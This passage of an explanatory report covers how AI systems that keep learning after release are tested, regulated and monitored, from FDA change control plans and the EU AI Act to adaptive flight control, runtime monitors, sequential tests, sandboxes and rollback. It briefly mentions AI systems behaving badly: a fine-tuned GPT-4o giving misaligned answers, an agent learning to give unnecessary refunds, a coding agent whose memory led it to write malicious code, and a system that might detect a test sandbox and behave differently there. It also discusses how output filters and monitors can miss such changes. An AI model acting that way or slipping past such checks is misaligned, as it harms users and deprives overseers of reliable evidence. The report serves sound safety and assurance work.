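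A gate limits the risk of error in each decision, but the developer also has to limit the total risk across updates. For 100 planned updates, allowing each a 0.05% chance of error keeps the total below 5%. If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the developer could allow 2.5% for the first and halve the allowance for each one after that. By the tenth update, the allowance is about 0.005%, which makes the test so strict that many good updates would fail.

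Feng and colleagues avoid this by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. In their simulations, the limit was 0.2 within any 15 steps, and older tests no longer counted. Updates can then continue indefinitely, but over 150 steps the rule still allows about two bad approvals. In a variant, the developer earns extra allowance by proving that a version is better than the previous best. If every approval earned extra allowance, a company could exploit the rule by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable as a replacement for the other.

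They conclude that an automatic policy can't control errors forever without giving up much of the benefit of updates, and suggest that human experts do a thorough review every couple of years. Their guarantees also assume that the patient population stays much the same. In a simulation in which the better of two models kept changing over time, the strict policy approved updates that only looked good at that moment. It ended with a specificity of 63%, whereas the original model would have had 77%. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), therefore looks for policies that can control errors while the population changes.

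### When versions come too fast

Developers can run many tests in parallel, so frequent updates are not always a problem. Cursor has released new weights for Composer as often as every five hours, and in that time a hundred computers can finish 3,000 coding tasks that take ten minutes each. But some results take a long time however many computers the developer has. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for cancer whose makers check its predictions against diagnoses over the following 30 months. If they updated the test every month, they would have made about 30 more versions by the time they knew how well the first had done.

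Separate versions for each user are even harder to test. Suppose a chatbot has a million users who each have ten conversations a day, and each user's copy updates separately every night. Testing every copy on 3,000 conversations would take three billion test conversations a night, while all the copies together would have only ten million real conversations the next day.

If the developer carries evidence forward from one night to the next, confidence in a copy falls with each update. Even if each update has a 99.9% chance of doing no harm, and the risks are independent, the chance that a copy gets through a year without a harmful update is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. Testing a random sample of the copies would take much less work than testing them all, and the developer could use the results to estimate how often the update procedure produces a bad copy. But a particular user still wouldn't know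 whether their own copy was bad.

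## What do regulators require of systems that learn after approval?

Product law mostly assumes that a product stays the same after inspection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a significant change. This suits a hip implant, but a company that retrains its software every month could need twelve applications a year.

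The FDA and the European Union now let makers update a system without a new approval if they described the changes beforehand. Aviation authorities have so far concentrated on systems that finish learning before they fly.

### Locked and adaptive medical devices

The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* (2019) defines a *locked* algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An *adaptive* algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The FDA divides that process into learning, in which the algorithm works out a change from new data, and updating, in which the changed version goes into use.

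The terms "locked" and "adaptive" don't quite match "frozen" and "adapting". A language model with fixed weights and no memory is frozen, but if it samples its answers at random, it can give different results for the same input, so it is not strictly locked. This has hardly mattered yet, because as of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. "Adaptive" covers both software whose maker tests an update once a year and software that updates itself after every patient, although the first is a versioned system and much easier to check.

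By 2019 the FDA had typically authorised only locked algorithms. It said it might need new legal powers to carry out its proposal, and Congress supplied them in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the main US law on medical devices. Under this section, a maker needs no new application for a change that follows a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews together with the device.

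### What a change control plan contains

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to put in a plan, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025. Makers may use another approach if it satisfies the law. The recommended plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned change, specific enough to test
- a protocol for managing the data, retraining the model, evaluating it and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed in advance
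- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will control the risks

Suppose a company sells software that picks out suspicious moles in photographs. The company's plan allows it to retrain the software on new photographs and to use the software with newer cameras. Each new version must detect at least 90% of melanomas and correctly identify at least 80% of harmless moles as harmless.

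| What happens | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| A retrained version meets both targets | Release it if it wishes, and record the change |
| A retrained version detects only 87% of melanomas | Keep the old version |
| A version for a newer camera passes the agreed tests | Release it if it wishes, and record the change |
| The company wants to skip an agreed test | Probably apply again |
| The company wants the software to detect another disease | Almost certainly apply again |

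If a company departs from its plan, the law will generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

Under such a plan, the FDA approves a device together with a procedure for changing it. The agency reviews the first version, but patients may use the tenth before anyone there has looked at it. Confidence in the tenth version therefore depends on the pass marks, the test data, and whether the company has reused its test set so often that the results are no longer reliable.

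*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to reach the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers tested it only on patients whose data they had not used for training, and checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. The overall targets set a fixed minimum, but if each update only has to match its predecessor for each group, bio-creep could still affect some groups.

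Section 515C limits how far such losses can spread to other products. Makers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If that older device has changed under a plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed before those changes. The changed version can serve as a reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

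### Can an approved device learn by itself?

A plan may include automatic updates, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning". The FDA says it will consider such plans, taking into account the device's risks and the agency's own experience. It suggests that makers set boundaries on what the updates can do. Makers should also state how often updates will happen, such as once a year or continuously. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes a plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

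The maker must also say whether devices will all get the same update or adapt to particular hospitals or patients. Local updates are harder to test because each has less data. Suppose one clinic has photographs of only 60 confirmed melanomas for testing its own version of the mole software. If the software detects 54, it has met the 90% target, but its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 80% to 95%.

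Few makers use plans of any kind. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. In the information the researchers examined, 72% of these plans had all four of a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

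Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. The number may be low partly because some makers have no important changes to propose. The public record appears to include no authorised device that keeps learning on its own while doctors use it, so nobody yet knows what evidence would persuade the FDA to allow one.

### The EU AI Act

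The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, covers both frozen systems and those that keep learning after release. Under Article 3(1), an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", but it doesn't have to. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Before release, their providers must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. In many cases providers carry out this check themselves.

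Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

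*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail this record needs. If it were enough to write that the system will learn from its users, the exemption would cover almost anything. Requiring providers to list each change would make the exemption useless for an adapting system, because its changes depend on experience it has not yet had. A workable record would have to set limits on performance and behaviour that hold whatever the system learns, and explain how the provider will check them.

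Article 15(4) also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose hospital software predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 100 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms, 40 would develop it without treatment. The software warns the doctors, who treat all 100, and only 10 develop sepsis. If the software learns from these results without allowing for the treatment, its estimate of the risk falls to 10%. It may then stop giving warnings, and 40 of the next 100 such patients could develop sepsis.

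These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Most systems on the market before the date that applies to them will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives some providers a reason to leave old systems as they are, even when an update would make them safer.

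### Aircraft and industrial controls

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, makes a similar distinction in its roadmap for AI safety, dated August 2024 in FAA slides. One of the roadmap's principles is to develop separate ways of assuring the safety of *learned* AI, which is static, and *learning* AI, which is dynamic. Urban Air Mobility News reports that the FAA believes engineers can establish the safety of learned AI while they design and validate the system. Learning AI keeps changing after that. In a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA warns that it may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile.

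The roadmap suggests gaining experience with AI in experimental aircraft and small drones, which need less assurance than scheduled passenger flights. This would produce some evidence at lower risk, but a drone's record is weak evidence about an airliner that learns from different flights.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits its guidance on machine learning to models that are trained beforehand and no longer change when the agency approves them. The second issue of its concept paper, published in 2024, excludes learning in flight. The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International set the same limit in their joint standard for developing aviation systems that use machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard was still a draft in 2025.

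Aviation authorities have a particular reason for caution because they approve the design of an aircraft type, and that approval covers every aircraft built to the design. If each of 500 airliners learned from its own flights, one approval would soon cover 500 different systems.

Engineers who build safety controls for factories and chemical plants have discouraged self-changing software for much longer. Their main standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. The 2010 edition lists "dynamic reconfiguration" and the use of AI to correct faults as not recommended from level 2 upwards. Dynamic reconfiguration here means that software reorganises itself around a fault, which is usually a smaller change than learning. Engineers can still try to justify an exception for either technique.

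Still, the required reliability explains the caution. A level 4 function that operates continuously must have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. As with flight computers, testing alone would take far too long to show this, so engineers rely heavily on analysis of the design. That analysis may no longer apply once the software has changed itself.

### Weapons

The current version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, dates from 2023. It requires new testing if a weapon's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, to check that the weapon still works as intended and has kept its safety features. Read strictly, this rules out learning during a mission, since nobody could run the tests between engagements. But if "operating state" means only a mode, such as searching or tracking, a weapon might learn within one mode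 without needing new tests.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that configurations usually change rapidly, which makes it harder to generalise from any one test. The guidebook therefore calls for testers to be involved from the start of development and throughout the system's life. It leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

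The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains why the US Air Force finds this difficult. Traditionally, engineers test whether an aircraft meets its technical specifications, then military crews test it under realistic conditions, and an aircraft that passes both stages goes into service. The report concludes that this process fails for AI because deployed models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data. The Air Force would need to notice when a model behaves unexpectedly, retrain it, and test it under both the old and the new conditions.

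Units far from home may lack the connections to send their data back for retraining. The National Academies expect that some units will need to retrain and retest models in the field, under poor conditions, and pass the results to a central system later. Until then, different units could be using different versions, each tested by people with less time and equipment than a test centre would have.

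### When do AI developers test again?

Chatbots generally don't need a regulator's approval before release, so whether they are evaluated again depends largely on their developers' policies. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, applied to every new frontier model and to updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also applied when a change in how people could use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, made an earlier safety report out of date.

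Other policies used numerical triggers. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic rewrote its policy around published risk reports in February 2026.

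A compute trigger is a reasonable way to catch large jumps in ability, but it can miss small updates that make behaviour worse. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o give misaligned answers by training it on 6,000 examples, which would require far less than a fourfold increase in compute. A chatbot that adapts by writing notes to itself uses no training compute. A fixed timetable would catch such changes eventually, but a system that learns daily could change about 180 times between six-monthly assessments.

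### Does locking keep a system safe?

Locked systems have the advantages of any frozen system. Every patient gets the version that the regulator examined, and the system cannot learn harmful behavior from careless users or attackers.

Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen challenged this approach in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019). They call the choice between locking an approved algorithm and letting it learn the "update problem". They argue that regulators should focus less on whether an algorithm is locked and more on whether it remains reliable on new patients, because even a locked algorithm can become unsafe as patients or medical practice change.

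A locked test's alarms can become less reliable when it is used on different patients, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a test detects 90% of patients who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, it raises 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alarms are right. General practices then start using it, but only 20 of every 1,000 of their patients are ill. There it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 16% are right.

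The relation between symptoms and disease can change as well. For example, a new treatment might make a once alarming blood result fairly harmless. Babic and colleagues also warn that an algorithm, locked or not, can be unstable, meaning that it treats two very similar patients differently.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off a commercial program for sepsis warnings in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and was causing spurious alerts.

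Supporters of locking can reply that such cases call for new versions, which the developer can test before release. A locked program also makes problems easier to diagnose. If its alerts suddenly double, the cause must lie in the patients, the data or the way staff use it, because the software hasn't changed. If the program had been learning, staff would also have to check whether it had learned something wrong, or had adjusted to the first wave of the pandemic just as that wave was ending.

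Critics of locking can answer that new versions often arrive late and that patients are harmed by the delay. A change control plan removes some of the delay. The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* presents such plans as a way to maintain a device's performance and manage its risks over time. But only about one in twenty recently authorised AI devices has a plan, so most still generally need another application for an important update.

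This is a good argument for regular updates, but a weaker one for letting a device update itself. Learning safely from experience requires finding out quickly whether each decision was right. Lyft finds out within minutes or hours of assigning a driver, and a poor assignment usually makes someone wait longer. The maker of the mole software may not discover a missed melanoma for years, and by then the software could have repeated the mistake many times. In such cases, independent checks before each update are worth some delay.

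Slow feedback also makes it harder to monitor locked devices, because a hospital may not know that its software has become less accurate until many patients have been affected. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes a discussion paper in which the FDA asks how to identify and deal with "performance drift", including changes in a device's inputs and outputs. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, some interested parties want such powers, while others think the existing ones are flexible enough.

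## What can be guaranteed about a system while it changes?

Regulators mostly avoid this problem by having developers stop a system's learning before anyone depends on it. Since the 1950s, control engineers have worked on systems that keep adapting during use. An aircraft handles differently at different speeds and altitudes, so some engineers wanted a controller that would adjust itself in flight, and they needed guarantees that would hold while it did. Researchers have since proposed weaker guarantees for systems too complicated for proofs.

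### Proving something about the update rule

An *invariant* is a property that holds in every state a system can reach, whatever it learns. The alarm that moves its number w halfway towards each reading has a simple one. If w starts between 0 and 1 and every reading lies in that range, w always stays in it, because the midpoint of two numbers in the range is also in the range. To prove an invariant, it is enough to show that the property holds at the start and that no single update can break it, so there is no need to list the possible histories.

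An adaptive controller needs a longer argument, because its actions change what it measures next. Suppose an aircraft's nose is x degrees away from where it should be. Left alone, the error grows by a × x degrees per second, where a depends on speed, altitude and damage, so the engineer doesn't know it. The controller pushes back by k × x degrees per second. It starts with k = 0 and learns by raising k for as long as there is an error:

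rate of change of x = (a − k) × x

rate of change of k = x²

The quantity x² + (k − a)² stays constant. Its first term changes at the rate 2x × (a − k)x and its second at the rate 2(k − a) × x², and these rates cancel.

If x starts at 4 and a is 3, the quantity is 4² + 3² = 25, so x can never exceed 5. The error grows from 4 to 5 as k rises to 3, the value of a, then shrinks towards 0 as k approaches 8. An engineer who knows only that a is between −3 and 3 can still guarantee that an initial error of 4 degrees will never exceed 5 degrees and will shrink towards 0. Flight tests could not establish this for every value of a.

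The guarantee depends on the equations being right. Real control surfaces can correct an error only up to some maximum rate. If that limit is 10 degrees per second, this aircraft can't recover even at the start, because an error of 4 degrees with a = 3 grows by 12 degrees per second. Sensor noise causes a slower problem. If the sensor always shows an error of about 0.1 degrees, k keeps rising by 0.01 every second, or 36 every hour. A large k is harmless in the equations, but real control surfaces respond with a delay, so a controller that pushes too hard overshoots in both directions and starts to oscillate.

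*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes a modern update rule in which an extra term pulls the learned parameters back once they exceed a fixed size, so they can't grow forever. The controller also calculates how much of the error arose because a control surface had reached its limit, and doesn't learn from that part. The engineer still has to know each surface's limit and which way it pushes.

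### The X-15 accident

The first adaptive controllers flew without such proofs. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968 and reached 6.7 times the speed of sound. One of the three built had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which kept raising its gain, the equivalent of k, until it detected oscillations of about half a cycle per second, and then lowered the gain. According to Dydek and colleagues, pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two, especially during re-entry.

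An X-15 broke up in flight on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The motor had worked at lower altitudes, so engineers had accepted it for all conditions (NASA, 2015). The aircraft slowly turned sideways and went into a spin. Adams got it out of the spin and into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth as far and as fast as they would go.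 After another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams could probably have prevented this by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, but he seems to have forgotten. The learning rule was only one of several causes. An important instrument had two modes that were easy to confuse, and ground control told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

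Jeb Orr, an engineer who took part in the review, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the oscillation. His team explained it with describing functions, an old approximate method for predicting when a control system will oscillate. This supports using mathematical analysis even when it doesn't provide a full proof.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with a replica of the MH-96 and with their own controller. They modelled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The replica lost control, while the new controller completed the manoeuvre almost as well as it did without the fault. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with a modern controller.

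That is too strong. They chose the 80% figure themselves, and their simulation failed to reproduce some of the reported events, including the recovery from the spin. The stability analysis also uses an approximation around the planned flight path, and an aircraft spinning at five times the speed of sound is far from that path. The simulation does show that the new rule can handle a failure that the old one cannot.

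### Learning networks in an F-15

NASA later introduced neural networks into a modified F-15 in stages. In 1999 the aircraft flew with a network that engineers had trained beforehand. In 2003 it carried a network that learned in flight how the aircraft's response was changing, but the results did not affect the controls. This is a simple way to check whether a network's results are sensible without letting it control the aircraft. It can't reveal problems that arise only when the network's actions affect the data it learns from.

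The second version closed that loop. As *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* explains, its learning networks reduced the difference between the aircraft's response and the desired one without working out the cause. This is useful after damage, when there may be no time to diagnose the problem. NASA flew this version in 2006 and simulated failures in flight. With one tail surface held still, learning generally improved pitch control, but the aircraft became prone to roll oscillations as pilots tried to correct it.

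NASA chose a more modest design for the Space Launch System, its new heavy rocket. A fixed controller does most of the steering, and a simple adaptive part raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its course and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. According to NASA, an F/A-18 flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories with this software in 2013. The adaptive part was simple enough for engineers to relate it to the usual stability margins, but that simplicity also means it can learn very little.

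### A fixed limit around the learner

Another approach is to limit what the learner can do, without proving anything about the learner. A monitor switches control to a simple, fixed controller before the learner can cross a safety boundary.

Suppose a learned autopilot must never take an aircraft below 500 metres. The aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second, and the simple controller can slow the descent by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 50² / (2 × 5) = 250 metres to stop the descent. But the monitor may take a second to react, and the learner is still flying during that second. If the learner dives as hard as it can, adding 5 metres per second to the speed of descent, the aircraft falls 52.5 metres before the handover, and the simple controller then needs 302.5 metres. The monitor therefore has to act at 500 + 52.5 + 302.5 = 855 metres.

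This calculation assumes the worst possible learner, so nothing the autopilot learns can invalidate it. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the simple controller and a few facts about the aircraft. The altimeter must be right, and the aircraft must still be able to pull up. The X-15's electrical fault affected instruments and controls together, which could have defeated a monitor as well as a pilot. The limit also prevents even a superb autopilot from making this descent below 855 metres.

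Speed and altitude suit this method because engineers can measure how far the aircraft is from the boundary and how quickly it could get there. Nobody can measure this for a conversation, where one more sentence may turn a harmless answer into a dangerous one, and the same facts about drug doses may help a nurse or harm someone in despair. There may also be no safe fallback, since even a chatbot that stops answering could harm a user who has just described the symptoms of a heart attack.

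Pacchiardi and colleagues make a similar point about *shielding*, a technique that blocks a learner's unsafe actions. Shielding requires a formal description of the task, which general-purpose models don't have. Developers use output filters instead, but they calibrate these on the released version of the system. A filter may miss abilities the system acquires later, or detect them too late. It may also keep flagging requests that the system has since learned to handle properly. Pacchiardi and colleagues still recommend filters for features that learning does not affect, such as toxic language.

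An agent's actions are easier to limit than a conversation, because some of them have measurable effects. For the customer-service agent that learned to give unnecessary refunds, the payment system could cap payouts at £50 per customer. A thousand customers could then cost the company at most £50,000 in payouts, whatever the agent learns, but the cap would not stop it from giving bad advice.

Where there is no clear boundary, engineers can check for unusual inputs and outputs. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, suggest placing one anomaly detector before the learner to reject unfamiliar inputs and another after it to catch strange outputs. In their flight-simulator example, data from one type of failure mostly resembled data the detector had already processed, while data from another mostly did not. After an alarm, the system might hand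 control to the pilot or, in an emergency, eject the pilot. Such detectors work with almost any kind of data but guarantee much less than an altitude limit, because unusual inputs may be harmless and familiar ones may be dangerous.

### Counting failures as they happen

Developers can also count failures in use and raise an alarm when there are too many. But they will want to check the count every day, and each check adds to the risk of a false alarm. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm is reasonable if they use it once. If they use it on new data every day for 20 days, and the system has not got worse, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

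A *sequential test* remains valid however often anyone looks. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets that the system is bad. Suppose a chatbot is supposed to fail in no more than 1% of conversations. The gambler starts with £1 and stakes everything on each conversation. A failure multiplies the money by 5, and a success multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

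0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1

so the bet is fair, and if the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that someone who starts such a game with £1 has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching £20. Developers who raise the alarm at £20 therefore have at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the chatbot's whole life, even if they check after every conversation.

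If the failure rate rises to 5% at the start, the gambler's money typically grows by about 4% per conversation and reaches £20 after roughly 73 conversations.

The calculation allows the chatbot to keep learning throughout. It requires only that each conversation have at most a 1% chance of failure, whatever happened in earlier ones. Within that limit, the chance may change every day and depend on the whole history. This is an advantage over the 3/n rule, which assumes that the failure rate stays the same.

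However, a long good record makes the test slower to detect a later decline. After 1,000 conversations with ten failures, the gambler has about £0.00000000002 left. If the chatbot then starts failing 5% of the time, the alarm will take about 670 conversations instead of 73. Developers can start a new £1 bet every day to catch such changes sooner, but each new bet adds its own risk of a false alarm.

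Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas applied sequential testing to deployed models in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2022). Their tests raise an alarm when a model's errors have increased significantly, but not when the data have changed in ways that do little harm. The tests also work when the correct answers (labels) arrive late and in batches.

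Late labels still delay alarms. If it takes a month to find out whether an answer was right, the test describes the system as it was a month ago. Missing labels can be worse, depending on how staff choose which conversations to check. If they check a random tenth of all conversations, the 73 conversations become about 730, which may be acceptable. If they check only the conversations that users complain about, they will miss those in which a user was happy with bad advice, as many of GPT-4o's users were.

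Some researchers use substitutes for labels. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) describe work for the US Navy, which wants software that tracks activity on aircraft carrier decks and keeps learning. They point out that nobody can directly measure the software's accuracy on live images, so their monitor measures other signs, such as how closely a new image resembles the training images and how confident the model is.

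They have tried this only on small pictures of rotated digits. A network trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees recognised all the digits turned by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those turned by 90 to 120 degrees. In a later experiment with several networks, confidence tended to fall along with accuracy, and the monitor raised an alarm when confidence fell too low. That is encouraging, but it is a correlation on one easy set of pictures. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a network could be completely confident and wrong. A system that keeps learning may also become more confident without becoming more accurate.

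### Sampling trajectories

Counting failures in use means some users experience them first. To find problems before release, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running many copies of a system through long simulated histories in *trajectory elicitation sandboxes*, pausing the learning at intervals for tests.

Evaluators can write the histories themselves, which is best for testing particular conditions or attacks. They can also use simulated users that react to the system's answers, which is more realistic. Evaluators can also let the system choose some of its own inputs, but then they have to check whether it detects the sandbox and explores differently as a result.

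Demougeot and colleagues have already built a smaller version of this. In the scenarios they wrote for their program that connects devices, each learning step includes the choice an ideal user would have made, so the program can learn from a long history without a person there to answer it.

Menzies and Pecheur describe an even simpler method, the sequence study. The tester shuffles the data 20 times, trains the learner on a growing share of each shuffled set, and plots its accuracy on the rest. The curves show whether learning levels off and how much it varies between runs. For a controller that has to cope with a frozen wing flap, the tester can ask whether it would learn fast enough to save the aircraft. But shuffling hides any effect of the order in which real experience arrives.

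Sandbox measurements could also train a *predictive monitor*, a separate model that takes a system's current state and likely next inputs and forecasts how the system will behave after learning from them. Each training example would combine a system's state, what happened to it next and the behavior evaluators measured afterwards. The monitor should also estimate the uncertainty of its forecasts, and warn developers when a system is becoming hard to predict or when someone seems to be steering it. In the best case, developers would learn of a problem before it happened.

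Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one early example, in which Eric Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a single conversation. Nobody seems to have done the same for memories stored over months. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments of their own.

A reliable monitor would be hard to build. Suppose evaluators simulate a year of use for 3,000 users and measure each copy every week. They get 156,000 measurements but only 3,000 separate histories, and if 1% of the copies go wrong, they have only 30 failures to train the monitor on. Suppose it still catches 90% of bad copies and wrongly flags only 5% of good ones. Among a million real copies, 10,000 of them bad, it would flag 9,000 bad copies and 49,500 good ones, so only about 15% of its warnings would be right. That may be accurate enough to decide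 which copies to test, but not which to shut down.

The sandbox itself can guarantee only a statistical bound for histories like the simulated ones. Chaotic sensitivity or unseen attractors could make that bound a poor guide to real use.

### Limiting how far the system can move

If nobody can predict where learning will lead, developers can keep the system close to the version they tested. Barez suggests *drift bounds*, under which developers would measure how far a system has moved from the evaluated version, and moving too far would automatically trigger a new evaluation.

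In a simple model, a drift bound can prove that a behavior will persist. The chatbot with two weights refused requests that scored above 0.6, and a request for help with an attack scored 1, the sum of the weights. As long as the weights change by less than 0.4 in total, that request still scores above 0.6 and the chatbot will refuse it, whatever else it learns. A bound of 0.4 would have allowed the first update, which changed the weights by 0.35, and blocked the harmful second one, which brought the total change to 0.525.

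The proof works because the score is a plain sum. In a deep network, one layer can magnify a change in another, as happened in the model with weights of 10 and 0.1. Developers could measure changes in behaviour instead of weights, for example by counting how many answers to 1,000 fixed questions differ from the originals. This catches some changes that weight measurements miss, but only on those questions.

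Pacchiardi and colleagues hope that developers will choose update rules that make long-term behaviour easier to predict. One option is a *contractive* rule, under which different states move closer together when they receive the same inputs. The alarm has such a rule, which also makes it forget old readings quickly. A system that has to remember a customer's allergy for ten years can't forget everything that quickly. Another option is to stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where predictions are reliable, for example by erasing a chatbot's notes every week.

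Rollback means returning to a saved earlier version when something goes wrong. Goodman and colleagues build this into their design by giving each network two sets of weights. The active set changes as the network learns, while the reserve set stays as it was. The active weights replace the reserve only if they pass the safety and performance checks and the reserve weights either fail those checks or perform worse. The designers can also require a person to approve the replacement. The monitor also keeps a set of test images to check whether the networks have lost anything they learned earlier.

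In the experiments, retraining kept the networks useful well beyond the original range of angles when the images changed slowly, but made no significant difference when they changed quickly. Rolling back to the old weights would not have helped then either, since they were just as unsuited to the new images.

Rollback also depends on knowing how far to go back. If developers save a copy every night and discover a fault after a month, they can find the last good copy in about five tests by testing the middle copy and halving the range each time. This works if the fault never disappeared after it first appeared. Barez suggests keeping detailed logs of what a system learned, which would help developers find the cause. If they don't know the cause, they may return a restored copy to the same users and it may learn the same fault.

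Barez also suggests separating the parts of a system that learn from stable parts that hold its safety behaviour. The stable part protects users only if the learning part cannot override it. One of Li and colleagues' driving planners got much worse even though its original network was frozen, because the added modules changed what the car did. A separate part that can veto the learner's actions is safer. It is a fixed limit, like the one that stops an autopilot from flying too low.

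### Checking the mechanism instead of the behaviour

All the methods so far judge complicated systems mainly by what they do. Barez proposes looking inside them using *interpretability*, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network do. Testers would check whether the mechanism that makes a model refuse harmful requests still exists, instead of sending the model thousands of such requests.

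For the chatbot with two weights, the check is easy. After each update, a program adds the weights and confirms that the total is still above 0.6. The check covers every wording of an attack request, as long as the chatbot correctly recognises the request's features.

Barez imagines doing something similar for a large model. If researchers had identified 50 internal features that produce refusals, a program could check those 50 after every batch of updates, while a full set of behavioural tests would have to wait for a checkpoint. Checking the features might also give an earlier warning, because a mechanism could weaken considerably before the model failed many tests.

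*When Safety Routing Breaks* describes a disrupted refusal mechanism, which is some evidence that there is something to check. But Barez says that current methods describe a fixed model, and that researchers have no mature way to follow a mechanism through millions of updates. A feature might keep its place in the network while its meaning changes, or remain intact while the model learns to bypass it.

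Checking only a system's weights can also miss changes caused by its memory. Shao and colleagues' coding agent became more likely to write malicious code when only its memory had changed. Testers would have to inspect the agent's notes or examine how the model behaves internally while reading them. For now, internal checks are a research proposal and can't guarantee anything about a large model.

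### How the methods compare

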